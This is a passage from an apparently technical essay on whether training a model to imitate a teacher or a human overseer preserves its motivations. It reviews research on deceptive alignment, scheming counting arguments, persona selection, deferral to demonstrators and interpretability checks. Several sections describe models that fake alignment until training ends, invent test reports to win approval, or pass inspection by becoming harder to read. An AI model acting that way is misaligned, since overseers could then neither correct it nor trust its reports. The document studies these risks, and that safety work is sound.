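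All three models then trained on Korean text. The bilingual imitator relearned Korean quickly, while the fresh network learned it much more slowly, at close to the oracle's own pace. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern. The two imitators behaved almost identically until further training, like the earlier pair of models that stored their answers to three queries in different ways. Here, however, the difference came from real training, and the researchers could attribute it to weights useful for Korean that the bilingual model still had. Matching the oracle's outputs had not required it to remove them.

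An oracle is unavailable in practice because it requires perfectly filtering the original training data. Lee's team therefore used standard methods to suppress the unwanted ability in a trained model, which then served as the teacher. Fresh students learned the desired behavior and relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teacher's weights still contained most of what it needed for Korean, but its outputs no longer showed that ability, so training on them did little to develop it in the student. One of the three suppression methods worked less well for arithmetic, where it had left the teacher with more of the unwanted skills and fewer of the desired ones.

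The student's leftover ability also depended on how much of the original weights it kept. The researchers shrank the suppressed model's weights and mixed in random noise, then trained the damaged model to recover the suppressed model's outputs. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the model relearned Korean, and the longer the repair took. This trend supports the idea that the ability survives in the inherited weights. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of filtering the data and retraining from scratch, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

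The advantage was less clear in a more realistic test. Lee's team tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights. Their method slowed relearning, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge dropped by almost 5 percent. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it trained the student too briefly.

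Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests that distillation could keep a teacher's unwanted motivations out of the student if developers filter out the answers that show them, but subliminal learning implies that the remaining answers could still pass those motivations on. The risk is probably greatest when the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did. Distilling this way takes less compute than most alternatives, and Redwood Research treats it as a central case, in which developers train a model's original version to imitate the version produced by reinforcement learning.

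## Whether imitation training favours the imitated system's motivations

Without shared weights, an imitator will acquire a human overseer's motivations only if training produces them as a way of predicting the overseer's answers. Researchers disagree about how likely that is and what training would produce instead.

### A planner without the human's limits

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that training a model to imitate people could produce a dangerous planner. First, a flexible model biased towards simple explanations should find a good approximation of the process behind human decisions. That process involves planning, and a procedure that weighs consequences is much shorter than a list of every decision a person has made. Second, the model will probably not recover the process exactly. Third, it may therefore plan for ends the human never had. Such a planner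 would probably also have instrumental goals, such as gaining money or influence, because these help with almost any ambitious plan.

In Krueger's example, a human plans over a limited period, or wants only a limited amount of something, and a model infers the same planning without the limit. Suppose the manager of a lamp workshop counts only the lamps made in the next 30 days. The workshop makes 10 lamps a day. The manager could stop work for 10 days to build a machine that raises output to 14 a day, or spend 1,000 days buying every other workshop in the region, after which the workshops would together make 10,000 lamps a day.

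| Option | Lamps after 30 days | After 100 days | After 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 300 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Build the machine | 280 | 1,260 | 27,860 |
| Buy the other workshops | 0 | 0 | 10,000,000 |

The manager, who plans 30 days ahead, keeps working instead of building the machine. A planner that looks 100 days ahead builds it, and one with no limit also buys the other workshops. All three would choose a supplier whose parts yield 12 lamps a day over one whose parts yield 11, because 12 is better over any period. If the training data contain only choices like that, the three planners have the same loss. The unlimited planner is also the shortest to describe, because its program doesn't have to store the number 30 or an instruction to stop counting. If this makes the program ten bits shorter, a simplicity prior favours it over the manager's own procedure by about 1,000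 to 1.

Krueger later clarified that his concern is superhuman planning, which he expects to be simpler than human planning on most reasonable priors. He is less worried about a model that plans roughly as people do and gets some details wrong.

Krueger also lists reasons for doubt. The human may know things about the situation that the model doesn't, and the model may then find a very different solution. Mistakes in the imitation may be fairly harmless. Developers could also restrict the kinds of model they train to exclude planners. He says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

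The experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt the first step, because they show that predicting a planner's choices does not always require planning. The taxi models that learned from a shortest-path program mostly failed to find a new route after a detour, which a planner would have done easily. The chess network learned from an engine that searches, yet it plays without exploring the opponent's replies. These were small models on narrow tasks, and larger ones trained on more varied decisions may well learn to plan.

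### What the whole record rules out

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to Krueger and to five other arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate any human extremely poorly. Since training pushes the imitator to become indistinguishable from humans, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome must carefully justify every step.

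They argue, against Krueger, that a predictor has to explain the entire dataset. The workshop manager could start buying up competitors on any day, so the unlimited planner predicts that the buying will start on the first day. If the planner gives an ordinary day's work a probability of one in a thousand, one such day in the data cancels its 1,000-to-1 advantage, and a second makes the manager's own procedure about 1,000 times as probable as the planner.

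A model could avoid this by planning like a human in most situations and without limit in a few special ones. Cohen and Hutter call this "curiously cumbersome", since the model would need both kinds of planning and a rule for switching between them. They also think Krueger's argument relies on two incompatible ideas of competence. A person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but that is very different from taking over the world to make sure the paper succeeds.

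They also consider that the mistake could happen because the human planner and the unlimited one differ by such a small edit that a messy learning system learns the wrong one. They reply that an advanced learning algorithm will probably make a small edit if it would improve the predictions.

Krueger has suggested that a neural network might learn general planning first and the human restrictions later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Further training should end that period for any restriction that affects the recorded answers. It would not add a restriction that never affects them, because the model already predicts those answers correctly. The dispute therefore depends partly on how varied the data are. Cohen and Hutter are right that a broad record of human life rules out an unlimited planner, but a record of choices between suppliers is too narrow to do so.

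The argument's starting point is also open to objection, because nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so there is no record of what people would do with it. The historical record shows that an imitator of ordinary people in ordinary situations won't take over the world, but it is much weaker evidence about an imitator in a position no human has been in.

Cohen and Hutter also reject an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that a system able to simulate a human planning must itself be able to plan. They accept this but deny that the system would use the ability to pursue goals. Suppose a model predicts what an engineer will write by working out which emails would get a computer factory built. The result is a prediction about the engineer, and no factory gets built unless something sends the emails. A model can therefore compute plans all the time without pursuing the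 goals they serve.

### An imitator that bides its time

An ambitious planner could survive training on even a very broad record if it imitated the human on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 as deceptive alignment. A planner inside the network understands that training will change its weights if it answers differently from the human, so it answers as the human would until training is over and then pursues its own goal. During training, it gives the same answers as a sincere imitator and gets the same loss, so training does not select against it.

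Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and they give two reasons why these examples don't fit imitation. First, a planner inside an imitator exists only because it helps to predict the next answer, so it doesn't need to model a world that continues after that answer. Second, the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part of the network that predicts what the human would say. A constant "yes" would do this just as well, so updates to the weights should gradually turn the planner into something more useful. They compare this to how a network that has learned to identify both pictures and music will gradually lose its ability with music if it then trains only on pictures.

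They say this second reason is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture. The bilingual model that kept its hidden Korean is another reason for caution, because weights that contribute nothing to the imitation can evidently persist through a lot of training.

### From one human to an amplified overseer

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction and models that only imitate humans. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily preserve the safety of imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine the common practice of training a language model with rewards while penalizing it for straying from a purely predictive version of itself. They find that this penalty doesn't reliably control an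 advanced agent when the predictive version is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted system.

The argument about fitting the whole dataset still applies in iterated amplification, because the imitator must predict the amplified overseer's recorded answers regardless of who helped write them. But it is a reason to expect the imitator to keep the human's motivations only if those answers still reflect those motivations.

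Suppose the workshop manager is now the overseer and relies on the model for forecasts. Each distillation step lengthens the planning period by 10 percent, and the manager uses the model's subanswers without noticing the change. After two rounds, the period has grown from 30 to 36.3 days. The machine pays off after 35 days, so the overseer's recorded answer is now to build it. From then on, an imitator with the manager's original motivations has a higher loss than one with the altered motivations. After ten rounds, the period is about 78 days. A careful manager might catch the change, but it would not show up in the loss, because every imitator could match its own overseer perfectly.

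Amplification also makes it harder to tell human effort from optimal planning. Developers amplify an overseer so that it will give better answers than any unaided human, and nobody has a long record of how such overseers behave. Breaking questions into pieces small enough to answer without planning might make the first distillation step safer, but later steps imitate an overseer who combines many pieces and may well be planning.

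Cohen and Hutter's argument works best for behavior that no human would ever show, so it also leaves a gap for small differences in motivation. The manager who looks 30 days ahead and an imitator that looks 33 days ahead disagree only about projects that pay off between day 30 and day 33. If such projects are rare among the queries, the disagreement adds almost nothing to the average loss.

A difference that has little effect on the loss can still have serious consequences. A planning period of 33 days is harmless enough, but the approval seeker described earlier invents a test report for the footbridge bolts, even though it matches the helper on every training query.

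### Counting the motivations that fit

If many motivations fit the training answers and only one is intended, training may seem unlikely to find the intended one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines this reasoning for "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. In his example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training encourages it to perform well. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It might value the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, since each goal gives it a reason to collect coins now and gain power later. In this sense, there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well. If we infer from this that training will probably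 produce a schemer, we are making what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument.

Even if most possible goals would lead a model to scheme, that is only limited evidence that training will produce a schemer. Almost every arrangement of car parts is not a car, yet people build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million.

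The count also assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual model, but training may favour one kind of model over another. Likewise, a diner who prefers Mexican food may choose a town's only Mexican restaurant over its ten Chinese ones.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which he admits is informal. It says that because there are many ways to become a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. His overall estimate of the chance of scheming is about 25 percent, for goal-directed models that are somewhat more capable than humans, understand their situation, and have trained with human feedback on long real-world tasks. That training is far from pure imitation, so the figure doesn't carry over to a distilled model. One of his main reasons for hope probably does carry over,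 which is that a schemer has to spend effort working out when to pretend, while a model that simply does the task can use that effort to do it better.

### The same count predicts that networks never generalize

Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) rejects both versions of the counting argument. It applies the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. Almost none of them get even half of the other problems right. By that reasoning, the network should have memorized its examples and failed on everything else, but networks usually generalize, and wider ones often generalize better.

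Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favor some. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, every event has a probability of 50 percent.

They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for its goal that training could fill with anything. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. One could describe its goal as avoiding lawsuits. But if it considered more and more plans, it would probably choose odd ones that exploit errors in its scoring, such as having staff clean the room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery. In their view, talk of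 goals is a way to summarize patterns of behavior. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

The addition example shows that we can't count all functions equally, but it doesn't support a figure that low. Testing on held-out problems detects a network that has only memorized its examples, but not a schemer or an approval seeker, since both would answer ordinary held-out queries as the overseer would. Neural networks' success on these tests is therefore evidence against memorization, but gives little evidence about which motivation produces the correct answers.

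### How to weight the count

Defenders of counting arguments reply that functions shouldn't be counted equally. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. Suppose that a model is a program of 1,000 bits. An honest answerer requires particular values for 500 of those bits, while a schemer requires them for only 480, because almost any long-term goal will do. This leaves 2^500 honest programs and 2^520 schemers, so there are about a million times as many schemers. This is equivalent to saying that a schemer's description is 20 bits shorter.

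The same weighting explains why networks generalize. A simple rule such as addition leaves most of a program's bits free, so many programs implement it. Far fewer programs memorize millions of arbitrary answers, because doing so uses nearly all the bits. Belrose and Pope's parody therefore doesn't work against the weighted count.

But the weighted count no longer automatically favors schemers. If a schemer needs another 30 bits to work out when to pretend, it fixes 510 bits, and honest programs outnumber schemers by 1,024 to 1. Byrnes thinks these extra bits matter less for very capable systems, since anyone who worries about such systems already assumes they can plan and deceive. He accepts that deception also takes extra computing time, but thinks the effect could be tiny. Nobody has measured the extra bits or the extra computing time in a real network, and the attempts to estimate volumes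 in parameter space showed that current methods could not detect a difference of 20 or 30 bits.

Another commenter asks what counting the possibilities adds once each one has a weight. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The commenter also cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a model was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, but learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would still have fit the new data.

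*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 post, compares estimating the share of AI systems with friendly goals to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Picking the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The correct answer depends on how the chord is drawn. Likewise, the share of AI systems with friendly goals depends on how one describes the space of goals.

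A critic of the post replied that friendly goals would be rare on almost any reasonable description. The post's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author conceded that counting provides some evidence. The large number of motivations that fit the training data seems a good reason not to assume that training found the intended one, but the probability that it did depends on how training works.

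### Characters from human text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three Anthropic researchers, gives a more specific account of how training works for language models, one that others had proposed in various forms. On this view, a language model first learns to predict human text, and to do this well it has to simulate the people and characters who appear in it, with their beliefs and goals. Later training selects and refines one such character, the Assistant. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this view as having become central to alignment research.

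On this view, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. This would explain why fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model malicious in general, since someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. The view also fits an experiment in which the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The training answers were essentially the same, but they no longer suggested a malicious character, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned.

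Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. In one model that narrow training had made misaligned, researchers found a feature that strongly controlled the misbehavior and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The training seems to have strengthened something the model already represented. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from earlier training may be easier to find and interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favorable to their view than it is.

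They offer a reason to expect this kind of reuse. A model that can already simulate many kinds of people has a flexible way to produce goal-directed behavior, and developers mostly train assistants to behave as a helpful person might. Adapting an existing character is easier than building a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

If this is right, giving every possible goal equal weight is a poor way to predict a language model's motivations, because training starts from characters that people have written about. It also makes Krueger's unlimited planner less likely, since most human characters get tired, settle for good enough, and have limited ambitions. But a humanlike motivation may still differ from the overseer's. The helper and the approval seeker are both familiar human types, and either could have written the overseer's answers.

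Some of the available characters aren't human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. *The Persona Selection Model* calls it very implausible that later training had encouraged that goal, and suggests that Claude drew on those stories to complete the character.

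Whether the character explains everything the model does is a separate question. At one extreme, the underlying network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only when this serves them. At the other, it works like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that neither extreme easily explains. A user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and broke off just before giving the result. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Before its later training, the model showed no such preference. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

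The authors are unsure how well their view will hold as developers do more training after the first stage. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled agents from random weights without human examples, as it has in chess and Go, and those agents are not based on human characters. The authors also suspect that the view could weaken when models work in settings very unlike anything in human text. Imitating an amplified overseer may be such a case, because few people have written about someone who answers each question by consulting many copies of a machine. It is therefore hard to say which character a model would use to imitate one. The closest match might be an earlier AI assistant, since the training data now includes text about those assistants.

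## What evidence besides the loss could show

An argument about what training favors can at best give a probability that an imitator is faithful, and it applies to imitators in general rather than to the one a developer has trained. To learn more about that one, the developer can look for queries that the remaining candidates would answer differently, give the imitator many different goals, experiment on its internal activity, or change the training method.

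### Asking when the candidates disagree

A held-out test is less reassuring for a model that acts than for one that answers isolated questions, because a model that acts partly determines which situations it meets next. If a model errs on 3 in 10,000 of the steps a person takes in some job, one would expect 0.03 errors over 100 steps. But the first error may lead to a situation the person never reached, where the test doesn't apply. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites an earlier result that limits the errors over T steps only to T²ε, where ε is the error rate on the person's own steps. Here that limit is 100² × 0.0003, or 3 errors.

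They propose an imitator that keeps learning while it works and asks for help when it is unsure what the imitated system, which they call the demonstrator, would do. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At every step it then does the following:

- It keeps each candidate whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all the more probable ones. The developer sets α to a very small number, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.
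- For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives.
- It acts with those lowest probabilities. If the candidates disagree, these add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three candidates remain during a database repair. They give "delete the table" probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.10, and "make a backup" probabilities of 1, 0.98 and 0.90. The imitator makes a backup with probability 0.90, asks with probability 0.10, and never deletes the table on its own.

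As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the kept candidates, the lowest probability they assign to an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. So the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. The chance that the true model is ever dropped is at most α divided by its prior probability. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, which matters because an imitator that always asked would be safe but useless.

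In the toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and tells a restaurant team which of four features a client wants tonight. There are three clients, and the demonstrator requests each feature for each client with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, candidate demonstrators. Clients quit if the requests clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which involved a client, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

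The two guarantees differ greatly in strength here. With α at 10^−14 and equal priors, the true model has at most about a 5 in a billion chance of dropping out. The limit on asking, which strictly applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, is about 2 × 10^50. The theorem therefore shows that asking eventually becomes rare, but the limit is too large to help a developer budget the demonstrator's time.

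This evidence concerns the imitator's function, and it covers new kinds of queries as they come up. It doesn't depend on why a candidate gives its answers, so the method can guard against bad motivations without identifying them. For example, a planner waiting for a chance to misbehave would predict the demonstrator correctly until it misbehaved. It would then disagree with the true model, and the imitator would ask the demonstrator.

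This assumes that the true model is on the list. Cohen and colleagues call that infeasible in many settings, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

The imitator may also have to ask too many questions. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the paper, described a hard case with 1,000 candidates and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, the 999 wrong candidates all choose the same disastrous action and only the true one differs. On each of the others, a single wrong candidate differs from the correct answer. Every decision splits the candidates 999 to 1, so the imitator has to ask every time. In general, the number of questions can grow in inverse proportion to the prior probability of the true candidate, which would be astronomically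 small for a realistic list.

A co-author of the paper replied that this case is very artificial. Most wrong candidates would fail early and in large groups, and if each answer eliminates half of them, ten answers reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. That leaves the treacherous candidates, which err on purpose at a chosen moment, and the ratio of their probability to the true candidate's. Another commenter sketched a variant in which the number of questions depends mainly on this ratio. The critic thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more, and nobody has a way to measure it.

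Training a neural network is also more like searching for one good candidate than maintaining a weighted list. Developers can approximate the list with an ensemble of separately trained networks and ask the overseer whenever the networks disagree. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that requiring a consensus helps only if the networks' chances of being acceptable are fairly independent. If ten networks each have a 30 percent chance of being acceptable, the chance that none is acceptable is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, when their chances are independent, but 70 percent when they all succeed or fail together.

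Networks that share an architecture and a training set also share much of their inductive bias. For example, nearly all of McCoy's copies of BERT got the passive sentences wrong, so an ensemble of them would rarely have disagreed enough on those sentences to trigger a request for help.

### What choices under many goals reveal

A developer can also give a model many different goals and study what it chooses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, for a sufficiently capable agent, these choices reveal how its environment works.

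Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and picks an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for each of these goals, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to another state. From the agent's choices alone, a researcher can then estimate P with an error of at most

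√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals with 101 subgoals and about 0.0075 for goals with 10,001.

The method relies on goals that offer two incompatible ways to succeed. For example, suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent will pull it ten times. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button first and the door then opens at most r times, or presses a blue button first and the door opens more than r times. A competent agent bets on the more likely outcome. If the lever works 70 percent of the time, the chance of at most 6 openings is 35 percent and the chance of at most 7 is 62 percent, so the agent presses blue for r = 6 and red for r = 7. The researcher can infer from that switch that the lever works about 70 percent of the time, without seeing anyone pull it.

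The proof assumes the agent is competent at every goal in a suitable set, which real agents rarely are. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also shows that the result holds for less general agents, because the proof can use goals with only two alternatives.

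This is evidence about what information the function contains. The theorem makes no assumptions about architecture or training, so its conclusion is the same for any two computations that lead to the same choices. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

It also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. The paper proves that no procedure can recover the probabilities from these agents, even partially. A distilled model that only answers single questions may be more like them than like the agent with the lever, so a developer would have to give it longer tasks before trying to recover the probabilities.

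The result doesn't reveal an agent's motivations because it takes the goal as given. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two determine the third under suitable assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the other two, while here the researcher infers the environment. An agent that secretly wanted the red button pressed would press it for every r, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the lever never works. A researcher who already knew that the lever works 70 percent of the time would notice the error, but the agent's ignorance could explain it as easily as a different goal.

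Competent agents with very different motivations must also have much the same world model. For example, the helper and the approval seeker could both work the lever perfectly and pass this test.

The method might be more useful for checking a model's honesty about facts. For example, it could detect a mismatch between a model's output, which says that the diamond is still in the vault, and its actions, which make sense only if the diamond is gone. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models for safety purposes like this, but algorithms that work at a realistic scale don't exist yet.

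Changing the goal is also a weaker test than changing the environment. If two quantities always change together, an agent can reach every goal in that environment without knowing which of them causes the other, but it needs to know once someone intervenes on one of them. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents that adapt to enough such interventions must have learned a causal model.

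### Experiments inside the network

Experiments on a network's internal activity can reveal how it arrives at its choices, which the choices alone can't. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which claims about a network's computation an experiment can certify, and what certifying them requires.

Suppose the claim is that some quantity exceeds a threshold. Many possible mechanisms would make the claim false, and some would be harder to tell from the actual one than others. For the hardest, one can compute the average KL divergence per trial between the outcomes it would produce and the outcomes of the actual mechanism. If the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best possible way, this divergence is the information distance, D*. A certificate that is sure to establish a true claim eventually, and that asserts a false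 one with probability at most α, then needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. (This α is the permitted chance of error, not the setting in the deferral algorithm.) He and colleagues also give a procedure that reaches this minimum as α becomes very small.

The rule of three is a special case of this formula. If an imitator never disagrees with the overseer and a developer wants to certify that its disagreement rate is below 3 in 10,000, the closest rate that would make the claim false is exactly 3 in 10,000. The information distance is then 0.0003 nats per query, and the formula gives about 10,000 queries at 95 percent confidence.

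Suppose the claim is about internals: replacing the activity of two components changes the model's answer as predicted more than 90 percent of the time. If the true rate is 95 percent, D* is about 0.0167, and supporting the claim requires at least 179 trials. If the true rate were 91 percent, it would require at least 5,200. Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials required.

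If D* is zero, no number of trials can tell the two systems apart. He and colleagues construct two networks that show how this can happen. One has four noisy units that feed back into each other, and the other is a chain in which activity flows one way. An experimenter sets the input and reads the output two updates later. For every input, both networks produce each output with the same probability. But they differ in integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts affect each other as a whole, which some theorists identify with consciousness. It is 0.28 bits in the first network and zero in the second, so behavioral trials of this kind could never certify that the first network is integrated.

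Recording a single interior unit distinguishes the twins with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four reduces this to about four trials. A different behavioral test might also distinguish them, since they match only at that delay. Partial recordings can mislead, because networks whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings when one of four units is left out.

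The twins were designed to match, but He and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to tell whether a six-bit string contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were right on all 64 possible strings. They then used interchange interventions to find which units carried the running count. A network reads the first three bits of one string, say 110, and separately those of a donor string, say 100. The researchers copy the activity of some units from the donor run into the first run, and the network continues with 010. If those units carry the count, the network should now answer "even", as for 100010, rather than "odd", as for 110010.

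The smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So the networks gave identical answers to every possible query but distributed the computation differently. These figures depend on the threshold, since a pair of units that succeeds 89 percent of the time doesn't count. In one language model, the smallest set grew from two units to three and shrank back to two during training, while accuracy hardly changed.

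The researchers then tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on tasks such as naming a country's capital. Each claim was that some set of at most k attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention, was enough to carry the answer at a given threshold. Before testing each claim, the researchers registered it with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89 percent of these counts fell within the predicted range. In one model family, recalling capitals took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger one, though all three models were at least 99.9 percent accurate.

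The usual practice of estimating a success rate on a batch of prompts is much less reliable than using the certificates. With 100 prompts, it produced claims that were wrong by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time. The certificates produced no such errors in 3,600 trials.

This is the strongest evidence available about computation, but it is limited as evidence of a faithful copy. The certificates cover only prompts from a fixed distribution, and each describes a single model. A developer can compare the circuits of a student and a teacher model, but a human overseer has no attention heads to compare, and nobody has certified that a large model follows a person's series of subquestions. If a developer can see only a teacher's logits, the stricter distance of Nielsen and her co-authors can constrain only the last layer.

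Certifying the circuit behind a behavior doesn't establish the model's motivation either. In five of the models, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction from the internal activations stops the model from refusing more than 90 percent of harmful requests. Removing it cut refusals from between 65 and 91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. Adding such a direction made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. The refusals therefore depend on this direction, but a model that refuses in order to prevent harm and one that refuses because its overseer approves of refusals could both rely on it.

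The claim about motivations that a developer would most like to make is that no part of the model is working towards another goal. Such a claim is hard to establish because it requires ruling out every alternative. One example is enough to show that a small set of heads suffices, but to show that no smaller set does, researchers needed 100,000 to 300,000 interventions for all the pairs of heads in one model. For the claim about goals, nobody has yet defined a measurement that could prove it false.

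### Inspection during training

Hubinger proposes having an amplified overseer, a human with access to a previous version of the model, look for bad motivations more directly. Each time the developers change the system that the model imitates, the overseer examines the current model with interpretability tools and tries to provoke deceptive or catastrophic behavior. The overseer is always at least as capable as the systems the model has learned to imitate, but the model may become stronger than those systems if it compresses what they do. Even a model weaker than the overseer might be able to hide something, since hiding could be easier than finding.

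Ordinary tests can't replace this inspection. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the example of a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. No tester could write such an input, but someone may eventually publish the factors. The paper proposes letting an adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. The overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it, and multiplies the two. Because the overseer can't run the model on the input, estimating how the model would behave requires understanding its internals.

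In one version of the proposal, the loss includes the overseer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so the model is trained both to match the overseer's answers and to lower that estimate. This could steer training away from deception before it develops, whereas periodic inspections can only catch it afterwards. However, training might produce a model that passes the inspection without meeting the condition the inspection is meant to check, for instance because the model's internals have become harder to read.

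The inspector also relies on the model's earlier versions, which could share its faults. Developers could keep old versions they trust and have them search for the point where a problem first appeared. With 1,024 saved versions, a search that halves the range each time takes ten inspections. The developers could then retrain from just before that point. This works only if they find the problem before the model can fool its inspectors.

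The main difficulty is transparency. The post concludes that the approach has little chance unless some model both performs well and is transparent enough to convince the overseer that it is acceptable. Even an acceptable model would fail the inspection if nobody could understand it.

Hubinger suggests it might be easier to check for a simpler condition that rules out deception, such as myopia. In his sense, a myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by the consequences of the output. A planner that bides its time would fail this check. The approval seeker might pass it, because choosing the answer the overseer would rate highest is also a fixed standard, and Hubinger notes that maximizing approval is compatible with myopia. So even a perfect check for myopia would not show which of the remaining motivations the model has.

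### Letting people choose the explanation

Inspection tries to correct what the network's inductive bias has selected. Imitative generalization would let people make the selection instead. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the procedure for the photographs of huskies on snow:

1. People judge how plausible different labeling instructions are, and how well each set of instructions explains the labels in the training photographs. Two models learn to imitate these judgments.
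2. A search finds the instructions with the highest total score, which is the log of their plausibility plus the log-probability of the training labels under the instructions.
3. People use the winning instructions to label new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a final model learns to imitate those labels.

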